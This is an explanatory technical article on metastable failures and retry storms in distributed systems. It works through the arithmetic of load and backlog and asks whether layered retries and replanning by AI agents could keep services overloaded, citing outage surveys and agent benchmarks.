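# Metastable failures and retry storms: can populations of AI agents get stuck in overload?

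## Failures that outlast their cause

A metastable failure is a breakdown in a computer system that continues after the event that triggered it has ended. The system still runs, and its machines may be working at full capacity, but almost none of their output is useful. The failure most often continues because programs take the routine precaution of resending requests that get no answer.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A service can complete 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Then background work on the same machines takes up processor time, and the service slows to 600 a second. Every second 100 more requests come in than go out, so a queue builds up. Eventually the wait is longer than the clients (the programs that send the requests) allow, so they time out and send their requests again. Now 1,400 requests arrive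 each second, half of them repeats. When the background work stops, the service can again complete 1,000 a second, but that is too few to clear the queue, so clients keep timing out and their repeats keep the load at 1,400.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), sums up this condition as "Up, but down" in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (2021). Throughout, he writes, the server works through its queue at full speed but finishes each request after the client has stopped waiting for it.

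A *call* is one request that someone wants answered, and an *attempt* is each sending of that request, including retries. The service above received 700 calls a second throughout, and 1,400 attempts a second once the retries began. *Capacity* is the highest rate at which a service can complete calls. A *deadline* is how long a client waits before it gives up on an attempt. *Goodput* is the rate at which a service completes useful work. The stuck service completes 1,000 attempts a second, but its goodput is close to zero. *Backlog* is work that has arrived but is not yet done, measured here in the seconds needed to complete it. If 5,000 attempts are waiting for a service that completes 1,000 a second, the backlog is five seconds. If the deadline is three seconds and the service handles attempts in order of arrival, every attempt that joins the end of that queue is wasted, because its client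 gives up before the service reaches it.

### Trigger, loop and three states

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the name and the framework in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on years of running very large systems. The *trigger* is the temporary event that starts the failure, such as a surge in load or a loss of capacity. The *sustaining effect* is the feedback loop that keeps the system failing after the trigger ends. Their definition covers systems with an uncontrolled source of load, called an *open loop*, where new calls arrive whether or not earlier ones have been answered, as when millions of people independently open a website. In a *closed loop*, each client waits for an answer before making another call, so a slow service automatically receives fewer calls.

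Bronson and colleagues distinguish three states. In the *stable state*, load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload by itself. In the *vulnerable state*, load is higher and the system normally handles it, but a large enough trigger would start a metastable failure. The third state is the *metastable failure* itself, a lasting overload with very low goodput. Clients cannot easily tell the stable and vulnerable states apart because they get answers in both.

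Operators choose to run systems in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handling nine requests in ten, the two together can serve 3,000. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database, which slows down so much that the application stops waiting for its results. The application needs those results to refill the cache, so the cache stays empty and the database stays overloaded.

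Bronson and colleagues regard the loop that sustains a metastable failure, rather than the trigger, as its root cause. Many triggers lead to the same failed state (a restart can empty a cache, and so can a faulty configuration), so an engineer who repairs only the latest one leaves the system open to the rest. The researchers also observe that the loop often comes from a feature added to make the system more efficient or more reliable. A cache saves money, for example, and a retry hides a brief fault from the user. Both are useful in the common case but harmful in rare cases that the usual measurements don't show. Brooker points out that more retries lower the daily error rate, so a team guided by that number will keep adding them. This raises the risk of a *retry storm*, a metastable failure sustained by clients repeating failed attempts.

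Huang and colleagues describe outages in which engineers drew the wrong lesson. In June 2014, a power loss at AWS left SimpleDB's locking service overloaded. The database's storage servers had to check in with that service regularly. When their requests timed out, they retried several times and then took themselves out of service. The engineers blamed this last step for the slow recovery and decided that servers should keep retrying. Huang and colleagues note that this can only strengthen the loop. About a year later, DynamoDB, another AWS database, failed in a similar way, and its storage nodes kept retrying. After a 2013 outage at Spotify, engineers added detailed logging for failed requests to understand the retries better, but the logging added work to each retry in the next outage.

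Later theory has qualified the claim about root causes. In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) proved that a metastable state requires a feedback cycle, at least in a model that tracks only how units of work move between queues. The same model shows that a cycle is not enough. An ordinary queue has a cycle, because leftover work carries over from one round to the next, but it has no metastable state. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2021 framework and its successors describe symptoms. They place the cause in components that are each well behaved alone but destabilize one another when joined, together with scheduling that lets the destabilizing effects dominate. Their simulated server handles 35 requests per time step against a normal load of 30, and a long enough surge pushes it into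 a retry storm. They argue that serving first attempts before retries can remove the failure even though clients still retry, so a feedback loop may be harmless if the server does its work in a better order.

They also report a metastable failure without overload, in which the number of active servers at a large gaming platform kept swinging up and down. The older definition would not have covered it. The 2021 vocabulary is still adequate for retries, because they do their damage through overload.

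### How often it happens

The 2021 paper gave simplified examples from Facebook but did not count metastable failures. To count them, Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 post-mortems, the reports companies publish after outages. They looked for a temporary trigger, for extra work that the system generated in response, and for the remedies these failures tend to need. The main remedy is *load shedding*, which means refusing some work early so that the system can complete the rest. They found 21 metastable failures. A case from inside Twitter, where two of the researchers worked, brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations.

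Retries were by far the most common sustaining effect. Huang and colleagues report that they sustained more than half of the incidents, and name eleven; their description of a twelfth, the AWS outage of December 2021, also has clients timing out and retrying. In other incidents, the sustaining effect was resource-intensive error handling, competition for locks or database replicas that kept electing new leaders. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest, at IBM in June 2021, lasted just over three days. Around 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or an unnoticed bug. Load spikes played a part in about 35 per cent of incidents, and 45 per cent of incidents had more than one trigger.

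These figures are rough, because the post-mortems varied a great deal in detail and the researchers had to use their judgement. They marked several cases as only plausible. One of the eleven retry cases, a ten-minute overload in 2020 of a cluster running the database Apache Cassandra, arguably does not belong. The cluster normally ran at 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity, which kept it in the stable state, so it recovered as soon as the trigger was gone.

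Metastable failures are uncommon. Twenty-one in 600 is about one outage in thirty, and public post-mortems already lean towards serious outages. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), whose authors are mostly at AWS, also calls them rare and says that timeouts, retries and similar defences prevent or soften the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. The reason to worry about metastable failures is their severity. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in the decade before the survey were metastable failures.

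The survey also led Huang and colleagues to extend the framework. Bronson and colleagues had mostly described surges of load that created more load. But the trigger and the sustaining effect can each either add load or reduce capacity, which gives four combinations.

| | The loop adds load | The loop removes capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger adds load** | Spotify, 2013: a load spike, then retries | Twitter: a load test, then slower servers |
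| **The trigger removes capacity** | SimpleDB, 2014: a power loss, then retries | A cache loses its contents, and timeouts keep it empty |

The Twitter failure began when engineers ran a peak-load test on a busy day, and the extra requests lengthened the queue inside a core service. Queued requests occupy memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection, the routine work of finding and freeing memory it no longer needs. That left less processor time for the requests, and the queue grew again, without any retry storm. Operators shed load in several steps, but even after load returned to its pre-test level, the share of successful requests kept falling. It recovered only when they restarted the service. Monitoring caught the problem before it became an outage, but an engineer looking only at incoming traffic would have missed it.

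### Older names

Engineers knew these failures as persistent congestion, death spirals or cascading failures long before 2021. Brooker recommends the 2021 paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, because people in control engineering, operations research and health care had already met the same kind of problem.

The early internet had a severe form of this failure. Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, described "congestion collapse" on the Ford Aerospace network, which he helped to run. A computer that receives no acknowledgement for a packet sends it again. If a sudden load pushes the delay beyond the longest retransmission interval, computers fill the network with copies of packets that are still on their way. The buffers at the switching points fill up and packets get lost, until every packet crosses the network several times and throughput drops to a small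 fraction of normal. "This condition is stable," Nagle wrote; he and his colleagues had deliberately pushed their own network into it, and the network stayed there. He also warned that more memory in the switching points would only postpone the collapse and then make it worse, because a longer queue holds more duplicates.

It happened in public two years later, in October 1986, when the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced part of the trouble to retransmission timers that expired too early, which made computers resend packets that were only late. He compared the effect to pouring gasoline on a fire. The repairs he and Mike Karels made included exponential backoff, in which a sender waits longer after each failed attempt.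 These repairs went into software that a great many computers shared, and those computers then applied them every time.

### Agents as clients

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results. The *harness* is the ordinary program that runs this loop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as calling the model, handling the model's tool calls and deciding when to stop. A *tool call* starts as output in which the model names a tool, such as a search engine or a company database, and the input to give it. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, or an error message, to the model. The model often sits behind a network service too, so an agent puts load on both the tool's service and the model's. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which explains the harness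 of the company's coding agent, mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which is the period between a user's message and the final reply.

When a tool call fails, the harness may retry it by a fixed rule, as a conventional client would, without involving the model. Or it may pass the error to the model, which can repeat the call or *replan*, meaning choose a different course of action, such as using another tool or starting a sub-agent (a second agent that takes over part of the task). An engineer can work out the worst case of a fixed retry rule by reading it, but a model's response to an error follows no such written rule. Replanning could reduce the load on a struggling service, but it could also replace one failed call with several new ones, some of them to services that were healthy until then. The question is whether many agents reacting to the same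 slow service in the same minute would form the loop that Nagle saw among computers and Huang and colleagues saw in data centres, in which failures produce more work and the extra work produces more failures, even after the original fault has gone.

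## Calculating whether retries can keep a service overloaded

Retries can keep a service overloaded only if they push the load above its capacity and the trigger leaves a queue long enough to make new calls time out. An engineer can check both conditions using the normal rate of calls, the service's capacity, the clients' deadline, the number of retries, and the size and duration of the trigger. The calculation is simplest in an open loop, where new calls keep arriving no matter how slowly the service answers.

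### The load condition

The *load multiplier* is the number of attempts that one call generates when attempts fail. A client that retries up to three times makes at most four attempts, so its multiplier can reach four. If every attempt times out, the service receives its normal load times the multiplier. When that product is smaller than capacity, the queue shrinks even while every client is retrying, and the overload ends by itself. A lasting retry storm therefore requires:

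normal load × load multiplier > capacity

Huang and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a system can never have a metastable failure if its normal load stays below its capacity divided by the largest amplification it can produce. The safe load is half of capacity with one retry per call, a third with two, and a quarter with three. If clients retry without limit, no load is safe. The formula also covers loops that reduce capacity. If clients make two attempts per call and overload halves what the service can complete, the safe load is again a quarter of normal capacity.

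Keeping three quarters of a service idle is expensive, so operators can easily meet the load condition without noticing. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports experiments in which calls arrive at 0.6 times the capacity of a language-model server. Each call can make four attempts, so the load can reach 2.4 times capacity.

The multiplier rises gradually as more attempts fail. If a share *p* of attempts times out, a client that allows up to three retries makes on average 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ attempts per call. That is about 1.9 when half of them fail and four when all do. If several layers of software each retry, the total multiplier is the product of the multipliers at each layer. For an agent, the count must also include any new calls the model makes after the harness gives up on the old one. A retry rule limits the attempts per call, but the model can keep replanning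 and making new calls unless the harness limits those too.

### The backlog condition

A service with a short queue answers before the deadline, so clients have no reason to retry and the multiplier stays at one, whatever its maximum. Retries begin only after something else causes requests to time out.

If the service handles attempts in order of arrival, new calls succeed on the first attempt while the backlog takes less time to clear than the deadline allows. The load then stays normal and the backlog shrinks. Once the backlog takes longer than the deadline to clear, every new call times out and is retried, and the backlog grows if the load condition also holds. So retries can keep the service overloaded only if the trigger leaves a backlog that takes about as long as the deadline, or longer, to clear.

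A surge in load leaves a backlog, in seconds of work, equal to the length of the surge times the excess load divided by capacity. Zhang and Wang used 107-second surges and a 120-second deadline. A surge at 1.5 times capacity leaves about 54 seconds of work, one at twice capacity leaves 107, and one at 2.7 times capacity leaves about 182. On a real server, they found that service recovered after the smallest surge but not after the largest, while results for the middle one differed between models.

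The threshold is approximate for two reasons. First, the deadline has to cover both the wait and the time the service spends on the attempt, so timeouts start slightly before the wait alone reaches the deadline. Second, a retry arrives a full deadline after the attempt it repeats, which gives the backlog time to shrink, so a queue only a few seconds too long may still drain. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) modelled a service that completes ten requests a second for clients with a nine-second deadline. The simple rule puts the turning point at 90 waiting requests, and their analysis puts it between about 65 and 100.

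A longer deadline raises the threshold. Zhang and Wang note that if clients were willing to wait 600 seconds, the same loop could start only after the backlog reached about ten minutes. Huang and colleagues describe the SimpleDB outage of 2014, in which a short timeout between the storage servers and the locking service helped to start and sustain the overload. However, short deadlines let a client recover quickly from a small fault.

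### A worked example

The example in Huang and colleagues' slides has a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a load of 700. It easily meets the load condition, because one retry per call doubles the load to 1,400 if every first attempt times out. The load would still pass 1,000 if only about 43 per cent of first attempts timed out.

The slowdown must also be large enough to cause the initial overload. The service has spare capacity for 300 requests a second, so background work that reduced its capacity by 200 would not overload it. In the example, the work reduces capacity by 400, so a queue builds up. The slides give no deadline. Suppose it is three seconds, each client retries once, and the background work lasts 25 seconds.

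| Seconds since the slowdown began | Attempts arriving per second | Attempts completed per second | Attempts waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 600 | 0 |
| 18: the wait reaches three seconds | 700 | 600 | 1,800 |
| 21: the first retries arrive | 1,400 | 600 | 2,100 |
| 25: the background work stops | 1,400 | 1,000 | 5,300 |
| 30 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 7,300 |

For the first 21 seconds the queue grows slowly. Then the retries double the load, and the queue grows by 800 calls a second. When the background work stops, the service has 5.3 seconds of work waiting, so new calls still time out and the queue keeps growing.

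If the background work had stopped after 20 seconds, only 2,000 attempts would have been waiting, or two seconds of work at full capacity. No client would have timed out, and the queue would have emptied in about seven seconds. The outcome changes between 22 and 23 seconds, as the backlog passes the three-second deadline. The same service at the same load can therefore recover from one slowdown but stay overloaded after another that lasts a few seconds longer, which is why Huang and colleagues treat vulnerability as a matter of degree.

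Ordinary variation in how long requests take can be enough to trigger lasting overload. Brooker (2023), in *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*, simulated a server that was busy 80 per cent of the time. Nearly all requests took 0.1 milliseconds on average, but one in a thousand took 10 milliseconds. Without retries, the queue rose and fell but always drained. When clients retried after 15 milliseconds, a long wait compared with the usual request time, the queue grew without limit. Two slow requests close together are enough to leave more than 15 milliseconds of work in the queue, so the requests behind them are retried. If every request is retried once, the load rises from 80 per cent of capacity to 160 per cent.

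### When each agent waits for its answer

Closed loops behave differently, because a client that is still waiting does not make new calls. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, warned that designers pay little attention to which kind of loop their test programs create. In Brooker's simulation, before he added retries, the slowest 1 per cent of requests took more than 25 milliseconds in the open loop, while 99 per cent took less than 1 millisecond in a closed loop with a single client.

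The wait in a closed loop has a ceiling, because the queue cannot hold more calls than the clients can have outstanding, meaning sent but not yet answered. If 300 calls can be outstanding and the service completes three a second, nobody waits longer than 100 seconds. Queueing alone therefore causes no timeouts as long as:

calls that can be outstanding < capacity × deadline

A service that completes three calls a second can answer 360 within a deadline of 120 seconds, so the limit is 360 outstanding calls. Three hundred agents that each make one call at a time stay below it. If the same agents each make four calls in parallel, 1,200 can be outstanding. If all 1,200 arrive together, the last would wait 400 seconds. The service would answer 360 in time, and the other 840 would miss the deadline.

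Once a client drops an attempt and sends a new one, the loop is closed only from the client's side, because the old attempt may still be in the service's queue. Brooker also says that closed systems do not collapse in this way unless retries turn them into open ones. If all 1,200 callers resend every 120 seconds, they send ten attempts a second to a service that completes three.

A service can sometimes recover after going over the limit, because agents pause between calls while their tools run. Suppose each of the 300 agents makes four parallel calls, then works for ten minutes before making the next four. Together they normally make about two calls a second, and the service keeps up. If an outage makes every attempt time out, and each call can make four attempts, each agent sends 16 attempts every 18 minutes (eight minutes of waiting and ten of other work). The 300 agents then send about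 4.4 attempts a second. The service can handle only three a second, so the overload can continue after the outage ends. If each agent made one call at a time, they would send only 1.1 attempts a second, and the service would recover.

This limit is calculated rather than measured, because Zhang and Wang tested only an open loop. They did cap their server's queue at the same product of capacity and deadline, which was 338. At that cap, service recovered in only one of two runs at each setting, so staying well below the limit would be wise.

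The ceiling also depends on calls failing slowly, because a client whose call is refused immediately can retry almost at once. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of software that switches between language-model providers, describes 100 clients that moved to a backup provider at the same time, hit its rate limit and retried every two seconds. Together they made 3,000 attempts a minute, when a free plan might allow 15. The backup provider remained unavailable to them, although each client had only one call outstanding.

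The number of agents can also change. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes agent workloads as "partly-open", meaning that each session waits for its own calls, but new sessions keep starting whatever state the service is in. If three sessions start every minute and each lasts ten minutes, about 30 run at once. If slow answers stretch each session to 40 minutes, about 120 run at once. The limit on outstanding calls then protects the service only if somebody also limits the number of sessions. Brooker observes that almost all stable production systems cap either the number of calls in progress or the rate at which they arrive.

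### Where the arithmetic can fail

These calculations assume that all calls need equal work, that capacity is constant, and that the service handles attempts in order of arrival. They also assume that the service finishes attempts even when the clients have stopped waiting.

A long prompt to a language model takes much more work than a short one. Measuring the backlog in seconds of work accounts for some of this difference. The limit of 360 outstanding calls is less reliable because it is based on the average call, and a run of long prompts could push the wait past the deadline with fewer than 360 calls outstanding.

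Assuming constant capacity is riskier. The agents that Lu and colleagues studied send their growing conversation to the model with every call, and the server saves work by caching what it computed for the earlier part. When too many sessions are active, their conversations no longer fit in the cache. The server then has to repeat the computation, so each session takes longer and more sessions overlap. In their experiment, the server eventually completed sessions more slowly than new ones started, even though it had previously handled the same rate of new sessions. Calculating only the load multiplier, which is one when there are no retries, would have suggested that this server was safe.

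The order in which a server handles calls determines whether a new call has to wait behind the backlog. A server that took the newest attempts first could answer some calls in time even with a very long queue. This possibility is central to a dispute about what causes metastable failures.

### Is overload the cause or a symptom?

Both conditions describe a failure in terms of load and capacity. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh and colleagues criticise this kind of account for stopping at the symptoms, which they compare to treating a flu patient's fever and ignoring the virus.

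*Modeling Metastability*, an earlier paper by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, defines metastability without mentioning load. It compares two copies of a system that receive the same input, one starting in its initial state and the other in the state left by a trigger. The state after the trigger is *weakly metastable* if some endless input makes the two copies' outputs differ again and again, however long they run. It is *strongly metastable* if this remains true after any finite stretch of further input, so that neither client input nor a pause can reset the system.

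Their small retry storm is of the strong kind. A server completes three requests a round, and its queue holds ten. Requests start to time out when more than four are waiting, and clients send at most three copies a round. A burst of eight requests drains away. After a burst of ten, the server completes three and leaves seven, which is three over the threshold. Clients then send three copies, which bring the queue back to ten. This cycle repeats forever, even if no new requests arrive.

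Only clients that never give up can keep a service overloaded no matter how long new calls pause. If every call has a limited number of attempts, a long enough pause must empty the queue, so the overloaded state can be at most weakly metastable. The load condition also depends on this limit, since a safe load exists if and only if retries are capped.

In the 2026 model, the server can handle 35 attempts per time step, and 30 new calls arrive in each step. A "retrier" represents all the clients and resends every unanswered call every four steps, without limit. New calls and retries wait in the same queue. The server and the retrier can each recover on their own. The server's queue shrinks as long as fewer than 35 attempts arrive per step, and the retrier's list of unanswered calls shrinks as long as it receives more useful answers than new calls.

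The retrier and the server can each stop the other from recovering. When answers are late, the retrier sends more attempts, which lengthens the server's queue. The server then spends its time on copies of calls it has already answered, so the retrier's list of unanswered calls does not shrink and the retrier sends still more attempts. Farahbakhsh and colleagues set the danger level for that list at 20 calls. They do not show the derivation, but the number makes sense because 20 calls, each resent every four steps, add five attempts a step, which equals the server's spare capacity.

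The researchers call this circular arrangement a *metastable fault*. Like the feedback cycle in their earlier model, it is necessary but not sufficient for a metastable failure. Whether it turns into a failure depends on the order in which the components act, which they call scheduling. In this model, the retrier resends too eagerly and the server accepts whatever is next in the queue.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to fix this by serving first attempts before retries, which only requires the server to keep retries in a separate queue. The server then answers the 30 new calls in each step immediately and has five units of capacity left for older calls. If a surge leaves 200 calls unanswered, the server can clear them in about 40 steps. Exponential backoff also prevents the failure in the model, but callers wait longer. Farahbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the usual response of shedding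 load doesn't address the real problem.

This argument does not invalidate the overload arithmetic, which gave the wrong warning only because it assumed that calls are served in order of arrival. The repair removes the backlog condition. Once new calls no longer wait behind the backlog, they succeed at the first attempt and their load multiplier falls to one. An operator may therefore have a less drastic option than turning calls away, though the evidence for it so far comes from a model, not a production system.

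The repair fails if first attempts alone exceed capacity. It also requires the server to recognise retries. Zhang and Wang found that OpenAI's Python library numbers its retries, so the server may be able to recognise those sent by a harness. But a call that a model makes after replanning would carry no such number, so the server would treat it as a first attempt and give it priority, even though an earlier failure caused it.

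Farahbakhsh and colleagues have a stronger case against the older account in the gaming platform, where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. A cluster manager tried to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it regular signals, called heartbeats. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the rest were overloaded and began to miss heartbeats. The manager put them to sleep quickly, but waking replacements took longer. By the time the replacements were ready, the old servers were asleep, so the new ones were overloaded and missed heartbeats too. The cycle continued even after the crashed machines had recovered.

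Overload makes the servers miss their heartbeats, but the clients did not have to send any extra requests, and queueing delays did not contribute. Multiplying normal load by the number of retries would therefore not have revealed the problem. The researchers again fix it by changing the timing. The manager waits longer than a replacement's wake-up time plus one heartbeat timeout before it puts a silent server to sleep. They prove that with this delay their model of the cluster always returns to the minimum number of active servers.

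## Tracing what agents do when a call fails

An agent's load multiplier is harder to find than an ordinary client's, because several programs can retry the same call and each counts only its own attempts. Suppose an agent has a tool that summarises documents by sending them to a language model at an outside provider, and the provider is too overloaded to answer in time. The failure passes up through as many as six layers, any of which may retry the call.

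### Six layers that can repeat one call

The lowest layer is the client library, the code a program uses to call a provider. Zhang and Wang note that OpenAI's Python library retries twice by default, so it makes three attempts before it reports a failure. Spring AI, a Java framework, allows three retries by default, according to *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026). A developer who wraps such a call in their own retry rule puts a second retry loop around the first.

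The request may then go through a gateway, a program that forwards requests to one of several model providers. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, adds its own retries and can switch providers. The application measures only its exchange with the gateway, so a developer may see one slow call when the provider received several attempts.

The harness is the next layer that can retry. *EffGen* (2026) describes one that retries a failed tool after one, two and four seconds, and only then passes the error to the model. Some harnesses contain more than one retry loop. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of personal agents, lists a harness called Hermes that attempts a model call up to three times, and the part that receives the streamed answer can separately retry up to twice.

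In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) measured how such loops combine in Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. A local program stood in for the provider and answered every request with an overload error. The code that sends requests tried three times in each of six rounds, so the harness sent 18 requests in about 260 seconds. The screen never showed more than "try 2 of 10", and the log entry read "after 3 attempts", which would suggest a multiplier of three instead of 18.

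Once the harness stops retrying, the model reads the error and can request the same call again. If a sub-agent fails too, its parent can start a replacement. Joshi notes that a harness may give a sub-agent a fresh brief instead of the parent's history. A replacement briefed this way has no record of the failed calls, so it is probably more likely to repeat them. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an experiment in which very small models repeated a failed call most often when they restarted with a clean history.

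The user or a scheduler that starts tasks automatically is at the top, and either can rerun the whole task. When Joshi's harness stopped trying, it displayed a final line instructing the user to send "continue".

These attempts multiply. The table uses the documented default for the client library and assumed values for the other layers.

| Layer | Tries at this layer | Attempts that reach the provider |
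|---|---|---|
| Client library | 3 | 3 |
| Gateway | 3 | 9 |
| Harness | 3 | 27 |
| The model asks for the call once more | 2 | 54 |
| The parent agent starts one replacement | 2 | 108 |
| The user reruns the task once | 2 | 216 |

Three layers that each allow three attempts can therefore turn one call into 27 attempts before any model has made a decision.

Three layers that each try three times can multiply load by at most 27, and random faults produce far less than that. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a service that fails half its requests while two layers above it each try three times, and estimates the load at around nine times normal. That figure is right only if every attempt fails. If half of them fail at random, the lower layer makes 1.75 attempts on average and reports a failure for only one call in eight, so the upper layer seldom retries. The service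 then receives about two attempts per call, and a third layer would add almost nothing. Failures during overload are not random. Once requests wait in the backlog for longer than the deadline, every attempt times out and every layer makes all its attempts.

### How models react to errors

A model's reaction to a failed call depends on which model it is and on how the error is worded.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) gives the most direct count of how agents respond to failed calls. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Agents switched to another tool after 57 per cent of failures, repeated the call after 21 per cent and used some other fallback after 22 per cent. The shares varied with the toolkit used to build the agents. Agents built with LangChain switched tools in 33 per cent of cases and retried in 24 per cent,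 the highest retry rate of the three toolkits in the study.

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave five OpenAI models tasks in which a tool refused one call because of a rate limit, which caps the number of requests a client may send in a given period. The agents completed 5 per cent of the tasks when the message stated only the cause, and 6 per cent when it also said "Wait before retrying.", a phrase that GitHub's tool server uses. In almost all the remaining tasks, the agents ended their turn. They completed 59 per cent of the tasks when the message said only "Operation failed.", and 88 per cent when it named the call to repeat.

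In this experiment a repeated call always succeeded at once, so the completion rates roughly show how often the agents tried again. They don't measure waiting, because the agents had no clock. When an agent read "Wait a few seconds and call" the tool again, any new call went out as soon as the model had written it. None of these studies measured whether an agent with a timer waits as long as an error message tells it to.

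The wording of an error message therefore affects load, and operators may not intend this. Naming the call to repeat raised the average number of tool calls after the error from 0.37 to 1.42. Retrying saves the task when the limit is brief, but in a long overload the same wording would encourage every agent that reads it to send more requests.

Woo and colleagues found the same sensitivity in open-weight models. They gave six models of 7 to 35 billion parameters a temporary error that repeating the call would have fixed. Llama-3.1-8B repeated the call in 98 per cent of cases. The other five did so in at most 37 per cent, and one of them never did. When the researchers moved the error from the tool's result to a note in the user's message, those five models nearly always repeated the call.

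Other studies looked for agents that repeat themselves too much:

- In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), between 12.5 and 22.2 per cent of trials, depending on the type of fault, included at least three consecutive calls to one tool once the fault had occurred. For timeouts the figure was 21.4 per cent.
- *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash, deciding one step at a time, made the same call with identical inputs more than once in 30 to 45 per cent of tasks on two question-answering tests. When the model planned several steps ahead, this fell to between 1.9 and 5.9 per cent.
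- *SciAgentGym* (2026), which analysed 6,617 errors in scientific tasks, found that the median model responded to only 32.9 per cent of error signals. Weaker models fell into loops of repeated calls.

These percentages count different things (failed calls, trials, tasks), so averaging them would be misleading. Engineers also can't convert them into a load multiplier, because a trial with three repeats counts the same as one with thirty.

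### What replanning changes

A harness retries by sending the same request to the same service, but a model that replans may change the request, the service or both. This affects load in four ways.

A service may no longer recognise a retry as a repeat of an earlier request. Many services accept an idempotency key, a label that marks two attempts as the same action so that the service carries it out only once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time slot, so a reworded request gets a new key, as does the same request from a replacement sub-agent.

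Leaving the choice of key to the model is also risky. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed models a valid key and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other OpenAI models chose correctly every time.

Replanning also requires model calls. A harness can repeat a tool call without involving the model, but each new decision requires another request to the model server, and that request includes the whole conversation and the latest error. In Xu and Wu's rate-limit tasks, agents used an average of 3,098 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) when most of them stopped, and 5,409 when most tried again. A failing tool can therefore increase the load on a model server that was working normally. Lu and colleagues'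 experiments on cache pressure showed that longer conversations can reduce such a server's capacity even when no client retries.

Agents can also shift load to another service when a call fails. Suppose two search services each run at 60 per cent of capacity and agents treat them as interchangeable. If one fails and all its agents switch, the load on the other rises to 120 per cent of its capacity. When that service starts to time out, the agents may switch back. No study cited here has measured such a swing, but tool switching was the most common reaction to MCP faults, so operators should know which tools their agents treat as substitutes.

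The last effect concerns actions that change something, such as sending a message or recording a payment. An error does not prove that the action failed. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a tool's response can mislead an agent:

- The request times out after the service has started or even finished the work.
- The action succeeds, but a check immediately afterwards still shows the old state.
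- Only part of the action takes effect, sometimes with a response that reports success.
- The action fails because another agent or program has changed the data in the meantime.

They simulated these faults in two office tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. As faults became more frequent, an agent that retried without checking repeated an action in 20, 44 and 72 per cent of runs on one task, and in 32, 52 and 76 per cent on the other. When a wrapper checked the outcome of a call before retrying it, the share of runs with a repeated action fell to 0, 16 and 20 per cent on both tasks. The researchers had instructed the unchecked agent to retry blindly, so the higher figures measure how much duplication blind retries cause, not how often models choose to retry blindly.

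Limbo, the set of simulated services in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), is a better guide to what models choose. Some requests to these services time out but take effect later, for example after 90 seconds. Liu and colleagues report that in these cases GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action 65 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 25 per cent. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

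An overloaded service produces this kind of late effect because it keeps working through attempts that clients have abandoned. Duplicated actions use capacity, and someone has to find and reverse them. Simple retries are also much less effective when an action has taken effect but its confirmation is missing. In *UndoBench* (2026), they recovered 21.5 per cent of tasks in that case, compared with 78.4 per cent when the failure came before the action.

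### A hundred failovers at once

The retry storm in *ContinuityBench* arose in a test of whether a conversation survives a failover, which is a switch from one provider to another. The engineers made the first provider fail, and all 100 clients moved their conversations at once to Google's Gemini, where the limit was 15 requests a minute. Every refused client waited exactly two seconds before retrying, so they all retried together.

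According to the engineers, the limit never had time to reset. The repeated attempts used up the network connections that their own machine could open, their proxy (the program that passes requests to the providers) crashed, and every conversation lost its history.

If the provider counts refused requests against the allowance, the clients can lock themselves out for as long as they keep retrying. If it counts only accepted requests, 15 clients get through each minute and the last of the 100 gets its answer within seven minutes. The engineers call the lock-out permanent but give no request counts that would confirm or refute this.

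They then replaced the fixed wait with one that doubles after each failure, up to 30 seconds, plus a random fraction of a second to spread the clients out. Their evidence doesn't establish their claim that this change is necessary and sufficient. The final runs also used a different backup provider, Anthropic, because Gemini's limit was too low for the test. The new rule allowed only five attempts, which take well under a minute. In that time, a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute could serve at most 30 clients, so most would still have failed, though without a retry storm.

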